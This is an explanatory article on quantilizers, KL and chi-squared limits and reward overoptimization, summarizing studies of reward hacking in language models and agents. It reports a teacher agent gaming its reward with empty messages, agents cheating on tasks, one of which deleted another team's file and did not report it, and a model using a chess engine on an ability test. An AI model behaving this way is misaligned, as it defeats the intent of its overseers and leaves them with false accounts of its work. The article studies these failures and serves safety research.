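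Commenters replied that the value of a bit of selection depends on the base distribution. Selecting the 30-character command from random strings takes about 143 bits. Suppose instead that people steer a robot by joystick and make coffee in half of their attempts. A quantilizer that copies the best quarter of these attempts will do better than the average person, and it needs only two bits of selection. It gets nearly all of its skill and safety from the people it copies.

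This reply seems right, and the equivalence supports it. An optimizer that picks the best of ten random samples can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was under random sampling, so it has the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer even though it maximizes. But a short output alone doesn't guarantee safety. One commenter noted that the two descriptions suggest different internal workings. A powerful optimizer limited to a two-bit channel might find a way around it, for example by using rapid memory access to corrupt neighboring data, while a simple sampling program wouldn't search for one.

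### Drawing from what people do

MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. For example, if an AI system's task is to reduce cancer rates, it might score well by causing another terminal illness that kills patients first. People would find this bizarre, so it would have a very low probability under the base distribution and a quantilizer would rarely do it.

Human frequencies also solve the counting problem. If people send half of their packages by drone, the nine drone entries share a probability of one half, however the software lists them. *Embedded Agency* points out that the designer can also trust the class of actions as a whole without trusting any particular action in it, but leaves open where such trusted distributions come from.

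The agent could draw from recorded human actions, but recordings provide little evidence about rare disasters. Carey's largest experiment used 3,835 demonstrations. If none had contained a disaster and they were independent samples, a designer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.08%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could multiply that rate by 100, to about 8%. A small $q$ therefore requires a great many demonstrations. People's actions may also be less safe when a machine repeats them thousands of times or in situations the demonstrators never faced.

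*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post by Adam Jermyn, considers training a generative model on human behavior and prompting it to act as a good person with a particular task. Such a model can produce plans for tasks that nobody has demonstrated. But it might imitate someone who only believes they are good. Stronger selection also makes it more likely to imitate unusual characters, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

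One commenter on the post argues that the comparison should be with systems that don't start from a model of human behavior, and that quantilizers are for tasks where the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. The commenter worries more about unsafe training data than about the tradeoff between selection and safety. Another commenter suggests feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that its baseline performance gradually improves. That would avoid a sudden jump to inhuman behavior, but the risk would still accumulate. If each of ten rounds kept the better half of the outputs, an action could end up 1,024 times as likely as at the start.

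### What an imitator can't rule out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an imitator can be an unsafe base even if the people it imitates are perfectly safe. The problem begins with the direction of the KL divergence. Training makes the divergence of the trusted people from the imitator small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it can still give some probability to things people never do.

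Suppose people never take an action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$, so the imitation looks excellent. If this action has the highest proxy score, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will take it every time. The quantilizer's density ratio for this action is 100 relative to the imitator but infinite relative to the people.

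Cohen and colleagues prove that such openings always exist for an idealized Bayesian imitator. The imitator assigns an initial weight to every computer program that might describe the demonstrator, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It then gives more weight to programs that predict the demonstrator's actions well.

One can alter any program that has predicted well so far by adding an instruction to start maximizing the reward once some event $E$ occurs. If $E has never happened, the original and altered programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot distinguish them. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ bits to write, the altered program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. When $E$ happens, an agent can therefore switch to near-optimal behavior while adding at most about $\Delta\log 2$ to its KL divergence. For a 100-bit instruction, this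 is about 69 nats (units of KL divergence measured with natural logarithms). This bound does not grow with how long the agent runs afterward.

More demonstrations help very slowly. They use up some of the simple events that could serve as $E$, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

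The theorem also shows that the bits argument leaves out a quantity that matters when the base is an imitator, namely how many bits it takes to say "now maximize". A single draw at $q = 0.1$ supplies only 3.3 bits, so a 100-bit instruction would remain extremely unlikely. But an agent that quantilizes each decision separately at $q = 0.1$ could accumulate 100 bits in about 30 decisions. A small KL allowance for each word or action can add up in the same way.

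### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an older open-weight language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral. After each reply from the student, another program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral also served as the base distribution, and the agent had to stay within a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation.

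With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which earned a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The first few empty messages used much of the teacher's budget, but Mixtral then predicted that the pattern would continue, so further ones used almost none. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same strategy with moderate success.

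An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better.

| Comparison | Preferred teacher | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral or the 10-nat agent | Mixtral | 84.7% |
| Mixtral or the 20-nat agent | Mixtral | 88.7% |
| The 10-nat agent or the 20-nat agent | The 10-nat agent | 82.3% |

In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

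A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they conclude that the agent exploited a gap between Mixtral and the people who wrote its training data. This is plausible but hard to check, since web text may contain many broken or empty transcripts. If so, Mixtral would be imitating its data correctly, and the mistake would be using that data as a model of good teaching. The experiment also doesn't show that reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and the harm was mild.

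One proposed remedy is the imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put an action at 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%. When the models disagree, the resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

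With high probability, one of the models the imitator keeps is correct. In that case, the imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to do something, so any agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the person. By the same inequality, a quantilizer's cap would also hold relative to the person's real behavior. Requests for help become rare over time, but the exact method requires too much computation to run, and nobody yet knows how to approximate it reliably.

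### When the base is safe

Even when the base policy is safe, a penalty for diverging from it may not separate good behavior from exploits. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in small grid worlds: a safe base policy, a policy that exploits the reward, and a good policy trained on the true reward. It tests whether any penalty weight would rank the good policy above the other two, measuring divergence by how often each policy visits each situation. In two of the four worlds, no weight did so in any of ten runs, with either of two learning methods. The good policy was so far from the base that any penalty weak enough to allow it also allowed the exploit.

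Training can also change the mixture of behavior the agent inherits. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies language models that earn a reward of 1 when a program accepts their answer and 0 otherwise. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor. If 10% of the base model's accepted answers to that question are exploits, exploits should still make up 10% of accepted answers after training.

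They checked this with a small network and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers on average. When each problem had its own designated wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the average rose to 16%, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. In ten runs with a learning rate three times higher, the share rose every time, by an average of 60 percentage points.

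The difference arises because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem therefore makes it more likely on others, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered. They recommend that developers look first for mistakes that the base model already makes on many problems and that the checker accepts. Two sets of fixes that removed the same number of checker errors led to final accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points.

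## What happens to flawed proxies as randomness is reduced?

When a system chooses less randomly and selects more strongly for a flawed proxy, the true value of its choices typically rises at first and often falls later. The turning point depends on how good the proxy is, how extreme its rare errors are, and how developers limit the selection. For language models, developers usually limit KL divergence, but this can allow far more exploitation of the proxy than capping the density ratio.

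### Picking the best of n

Much of the evidence comes from best-of-n selection, in which a system draws $n$ candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Increasing $n$ makes the selection less random. The method is closely related to a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$, because both make any outcome at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

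The system can return an output $a$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it. Each draw does so with probability $b(a)$, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

$$\pi_n(a) \le n\,b(a).$$

The quantilizer's bound on expected harm follows from this cap alone, so best-of-n selection also causes at most $n$ times the expected harm of the base distribution. In the toy case of 1,000 plans, the best of ten draws is the exploit with probability $1-0.999^{10} \approx 0.00996$, which gives an expected harm of 9.96, compared with 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

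Best-of-n and the quantilizer treat lower-scoring outputs differently. Let $u$ be an output's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n multiplies the output's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, which rises smoothly to $n$ for the best output. The quantilizer multiplies it by $n$ above the cutoff and by zero below.

| | Best of 10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 10 |
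| Chance that the output comes from the top tenth | 65% | 100% |
| Average percentile of the output | 91 | 95 |
| KL divergence from the base | 1.40 | 2.30 |

The quantilizer selects more strongly under the same cap, which fits Taylor's proof that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. Best-of-n takes less compute, since it needs only ten samples here.

### Scoring against a gold standard

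Researchers can't measure a true objective that nobody has written down, so they often use a stand-in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true reward and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

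They optimized old GPT-3 models against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy, and $\alpha$ is not the temperature. The first term describes the early gain and the second the later loss. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if the gold score peaked at $n = 20$, it would return to its starting level at about $n = 9{,}700$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted well the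 later results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores and smaller declines. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute these declines mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Ordinary independent noise can't explain the declines, because with such noise a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

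Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise and fall, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal exposure to a proxy's errors. At equal proxy scores, the two methods had similar curves, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Best-of-n's cap on its density ratio, which reinforcement learning lacks, gave no visible advantage, possibly because these proxies made common, mild errors and a cap helps most against rare, extreme ones.

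Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the reward. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

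### Lowering the temperature

These studies measure distance from a starting model. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead varied randomness directly. They lowered the temperature in steps for two kinds of policy, one trained with an entropy bonus and one that applied a softmax to the long-run values of actions.

Their environments were small enough to solve almost exactly. They included grids, some with a cliff to avoid, and worlds with random or tree-shaped connections between states. For each environment, the researchers drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then checked whether the true reward ended below its peak as the temperature fell.

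An intermediate amount of randomness beat the least random policy in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. In the rest, an agent that stayed more random to be safe would have gained nothing. The proxies were random blends, not rewards that a designer had written or that a capable agent had learned to exploit, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often reward hacking occurs in practice.

With only three actions, a policy's true value can rise and then fall as its randomness is reduced. Suppose a useless action has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0, an honest action scores 3 and is worth 3, and an exploit scores 4 but is worth only 1. A softmax policy then behaves as follows.

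| Temperature | Chance of useless action | Chance of honest action | Chance of exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | Almost 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Lowering the temperature helps at first because it removes the useless action. Once that action is nearly gone, lowering the temperature further mostly shifts probability from the honest action to the exploit.

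Karwowski and colleagues explain the general case with geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. These points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function increases steadily in one direction through it. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along that face. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, both rewards increase until the policy reaches the face, but moving along a face can lower the true reward.

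Designers who can put an upper limit on the angle can use this picture to decide when to stop training. They stop once a further change in behavior brings so little proxy reward that some true reward within that limit could be falling. In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is cautious because it guards against every reward within the limit, even though most would have kept rising.

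### A high score at a low KL divergence

In the standard method of training language models on human preferences, developers subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every positive $c$. If proxy scores under the base model have such a tail and a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

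Suppose a score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the base distribution, for any $t$ above 1. Suppose also that the very high scores are all due to errors, so outputs with those scores are no better than average. Consider a policy that picks an output scoring above $t$ with probability $100/t$ and otherwise behaves like the base distribution.

| Threshold $t$ | Base chance of exceeding $t$ | Policy's chance of exceeding $t$ | Gain in expected proxy score | KL divergence | Largest density ratio |
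|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1% | About 150 | 0.22 | $10^{10}$ |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.01% | About 150 | 0.003 | $10^{14}$ |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.0001% | About 150 | 0.00004 | $10^{18}$ |

In every row, the policy gains about 150 points of proxy score and no true value. The KL divergence falls toward zero because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio under the policy. A more extreme exploit produces the same gain with less frequent use, and the logarithm grows too slowly to offset the lower frequency.

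If the scores are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of $K$ can raise the expected score by at most $\sqrt{2K}$. For the KL divergence of 0.22 in the top row, the increase is at most 0.66, compared with 150 in the heavy-tailed case.

The theorem doesn't show that a policy with a small KL divergence misbehaves often. In the top row, the policy acts like the base distribution 99% of the time. If there is a limit to the harm any exploit can do, using exploits less often lowers the expected harm. The danger is greater when harm grows with the score, because the expected harm can then stay large however rarely the policy uses the exploit.

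Choosing at random among high-scoring outputs doesn't restore the lost usefulness. Kwa and colleagues also analyze a system that, much like a quantilizer, samples from the base distribution but keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises, because almost every output above a very high threshold is there due to error. As in the earlier case of five top-ranked exploits, the density cap limits how often a quantilizer picks an overrated output but doesn't identify which outputs are overrated.

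Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two older open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. The scores of sampled text looked roughly normal in most tests, although one test of Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score unusually highly. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So the catastrophic case didn't seem to apply to these models, though a stronger search might have found more extreme scores.

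Kwa and colleagues prove that true value keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even when the errors are light-tailed. In one of their examples, true values are standard normal, and the score is exact except for outputs worth between −1 and 1, where it contains noise with a variance of 4. The score is right on average at every level of true value, but a score of 8 is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from one that is really worth 8. Even very strong selection therefore yields outputs worth no more than about 1. Kwa and colleagues think that some link between errors and true value explains the declines that Gao and colleagues found.

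Developers could prevent heavy tails by limiting the range of the reward. This works if extreme scores are always mistakes, but it can introduce a new error if some extreme outcomes are real. For example, a stock-trading agent would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both were beyond the limit.

### Three limits compared

The *chi-squared divergence* lies between KL divergence and a cap on the density ratio. It is the average density ratio under the policy, minus 1:

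$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)} - 1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, chi-squared averages the ratio itself, and a cap limits its largest value. In the heavy-tailed example, chi-squared rises from about $10^8$ in the top row to $10^{12}$ in the bottom row, while KL divergence shrinks. A chi-squared limit would therefore rule out all three policies.

It also gives a simple guarantee. Let $c(a)$ be any cost, with mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ under the base distribution. Then

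$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \bar c = \sum_a b(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}-1\right)\left(c(a)-\bar c\right) \le \sigma_c\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,b)}.$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average product of two quantities by their typical sizes. Chi-squared therefore suits a designer who can limit the standard deviation of the proxy's errors. That requirement is stricter than limiting their plain average, as a density-ratio cap requires, but weaker than limiting their exponential average, as a KL penalty requires.

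In the toy case, a random draw from the top 100 of 1,000 plans has a largest density ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.30. Suppose a designer sets a limit on each of these measures just high enough to allow that draw. The table shows the greatest harm a policy could do within each limit.

| Limit | Greatest chance of the exploit | Greatest expected harm |
|---|---|---|
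| Density ratio at most 10 | 1% | 10 |
| Chi-squared at most 9 | 9.6% | 96 |
| KL divergence at most 2.30 | 43% | 432 |

All three limits allow the same cautious policy, but the KL limit also allows one that takes the exploit almost half the time. An agent seeking proxy reward would have good reason to prefer that policy if the exploit scored far higher than the other actions.

The two penalties also differ in the policies they produce. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares these policies for rewards between 0 and $R$ and a penalty weight of $\beta$. Under a KL penalty, the density ratio can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty limits the ratio to about $1 + R/\beta$, up to a constant factor. When $R$ is ten times $\beta$, these expressions equal about 22,026 and 11.

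Huang and colleagues use this mixed penalty to train language models directly on preference pairs. Their method changes one line of a popular algorithm, Direct Preference Optimization, so that the density ratio appears alongside its logarithm. They prove that the trained model does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, meaning any policy whose average density ratio is small. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so it may be loose in practice.

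Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the chi-squared penalty from a different starting point. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward under a base policy. Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta V$ be a new policy's gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations under the base policy. They prove that

$$\Delta V \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta S - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

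The bound follows from the inequality above. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so it can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain.

For decisions over many steps, the bound compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action there. Comparing only their actions can be misleading. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looked close to it when only actions were compared, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

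Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an agent with no penalty blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway moving. The language model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
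|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the insulin and pandemic tasks, penalizing changes in visits instead of actions mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared. For the language model, penalizing visits is equivalent to penalizing actions because each answer counts as a single decision. Chi-squared did better than KL by 0.13 for the language model, but the standard deviation among the KL runs was 0.27, so the evidence for its advantage there is weak.

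These figures also use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers could find only because they knew the true reward. Chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights, which may be more useful to designers than slightly better peak performance.

### Choosing how much to randomize

The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen has proposed setting a quantilizer's $q$ from the quality of the proxy instead of picking it by hand. A better proxy can then allow stronger selection with about the same damage from its errors.

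Under the earlier limit, a quantilizer's expected loss is at most $k/q$, where $k$ is the proxy's average error, so a designer who will accept an expected loss of $L$ can set $q = k/L$. With $L = 0.5$, an average error of 0.05 gives $q = 0.1$, and reducing that error tenfold to 0.005 gives $q = 0.01$.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives another version, based on correlation. A quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is at most $1/q - 1$. If the scores of single decisions are normally distributed, the values of $q$ with the best guarantees are roughly as follows.

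| Correlation between proxy and true reward | Best $q$ | Guaranteed true gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.48 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 2.26 |

Even a correlation of 0.9, which would be high for most measures of human preference, supports only a mild preference for the top fifth of outputs. Much stronger selection might still work well, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

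Both versions depend on measuring the proxy's quality, and ordinary samples can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the average error seems to be 0.05, but the proxy also overrates one output in 10,000 by 1,000 points. This triples the average error to 0.15, but a test of 1,000 outputs would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Developers may also be tempted to select a little more strongly than the formula allows, since each small step seems to do little harm. A value derived from a formula might be easier to defend against this pressure than one picked by hand.

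When people's preferences are the source of the proxy, the amount of data also limits how much selection is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study this in a model where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ comparisons train the proxy and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, a policy with KL budget $K$ can gain at most

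$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ term is the light-tailed limit of $\sqrt{2K}$ from earlier. The other term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the rest. The policy therefore can't do better, on average, than picking the best relevant response in the data.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of this limit. Their two bounds imply that ten times as much data justifies raising the KL budget by roughly 1.2 to 2.3 nats. In their model, selection beyond that budget gains nothing, but it also does no harm because the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. Real reward models fall short of that, so the formula is a better guide to when selection stops being useful than to when it becomes dangerous.

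The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the test found the value of $n$ up to 8,192 at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. As predicted, this peak grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$. A softmax over the same candidates gave nearly the same fit. But for the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well. Its $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.990, compared with 0.992 for the square-root curve. Under either curve, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data.

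If developers can obtain some true scores, they can tune the randomness directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* does this for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. Soft best-of-n picks among the $n$ candidates with probabilities that rise with their proxy scores. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of candidates at random, then keeps the best. Its largest density ratio equals the average number of candidates, and it is easy to adjust because it has only one setting.

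Under the soft rule, true reward peaks when the covariance between true reward and proxy rank is zero among the outputs the rule currently selects. If the covariance is positive, higher-ranked outputs are still better on average, so the system should favor them more strongly. If it is negative, the system already favors them too strongly. The tuning method, HedgeTune, estimates the peak from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

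In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward only for answers in the top 5% of proxy scores. From about $n = 50$, the tuned soft rule achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another experiment, they trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences, corrupting 25% of the labels for some of them. Tuning again avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy was consistently wrong, the best setting was to ignore it and sample from the base model.

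Most of this benefit seems to come from selecting less strongly rather than from randomness itself, because ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ also avoided the decline. The tuning maximizes average true reward on a sample, so it can miss an exploit too rare to appear there. It is therefore better suited to correcting common errors, such as a preference for long answers, than to preventing a rare catastrophe.

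None of these language model experiments varies an entropy bonus, so none directly tests whether higher policy entropy during reinforcement learning makes a language model exploit its reward less often. Gao and colleagues changed the number of candidates and the KL penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues compared two penalties for moving away from the base policy, and the two studies of tuning changed how strongly a fixed model's outputs were selected. The entropy experiments by Karwowski and colleagues come closest, but they use tiny environments. Their results may not carry over to language models, because an entropy bonus on a language model's next word favors all words equally, including those that make no sense.

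A direct test would be to train otherwise identical language models with different entropy bonuses and count how often each exploits the proxy, with the randomness on and off. The models would have to be compared at equal proxy scores, because a high-entropy model might otherwise exploit the proxy less only because it had learned less.

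## How likely is a random draw to be catastrophic?

The chance that a random draw is catastrophic is the total probability that the distribution assigns to catastrophic plans. For a modest task, that chance may be tiny on each draw, but the chance of at least one catastrophe grows as the system keeps drawing. For a very ambitious goal, most successful plans may be dangerous, in which case choosing among them at random gives almost no protection.

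### An average of ten

In the toy case of 1,000 plans, a random draw from the top 100 has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and otherwise does none, so its expected harm is 10. That average may be all that matters to someone who can absorb many losses, but someone who couldn't recover from a loss of 1,000 needs to know how likely it is.

The quantilizer's bound on expected cost also limits the chance of catastrophe. If every catastrophic plan has a cost of 1 and every other plan has a cost of 0, the expected cost equals the chance of catastrophe. If people cause a catastrophe once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer that draws from their behavior does so at most once in 100,000.

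That may be acceptable for one decision, but most systems make many. If each draw has a chance $p$ of being catastrophic and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Dangerous share of each draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
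| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The toy case's 1% risk of catastrophe per draw becomes a 63% risk over 100 draws. To keep the total risk at 1% over a million draws, designers would need a risk of about one in 100 million per draw. Ordinary testing can't confirm a rate that low, because reaching 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

### Rare behavior in deployed models

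Language models usually sample their outputs, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks. As of December 2026, the average across 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one cheat would be 55% at a rate of 0.8% per run, and almost 100% at a rate of 8.0%.

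Few of these cheats would be catastrophes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheat in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

An average rate can also hide a high rate on one task. A model that cheats in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 has an average of 0.8%, but a user who runs that one task 100 times will almost certainly see cheating. The rate can depend heavily on how a task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability", with a strong chess program available. The model used the program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's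 own thinking, the model used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts can't rule out a true rate as high as 45%, but even that is far below the rate seen without the file.

Gray Swan's public red-teaming, in which people try to make models break their rules, supports the same conclusion. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, nearly everyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants did. Either a small group made most of the attempts or successes are concentrated among skilled attackers, and in both cases the average success rate describes hardly anyone's risk.

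Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from behaviors too rare to appear in a normal test. They give each prompt $x_i$ its own probability $p_i$ of producing the behavior, which they can measure even when a typical answer looks harmless. With one answer sampled per prompt, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

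Most of this risk often comes from a few unusually effective prompts, and a deployment larger than the test will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the worst prompt's probability $p$ grows fairly regularly with the number of prompts, with $-\log p$ shrinking by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold increase. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%, then $-\log p$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two-thirds. Extending the pattern gives about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate the trend by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

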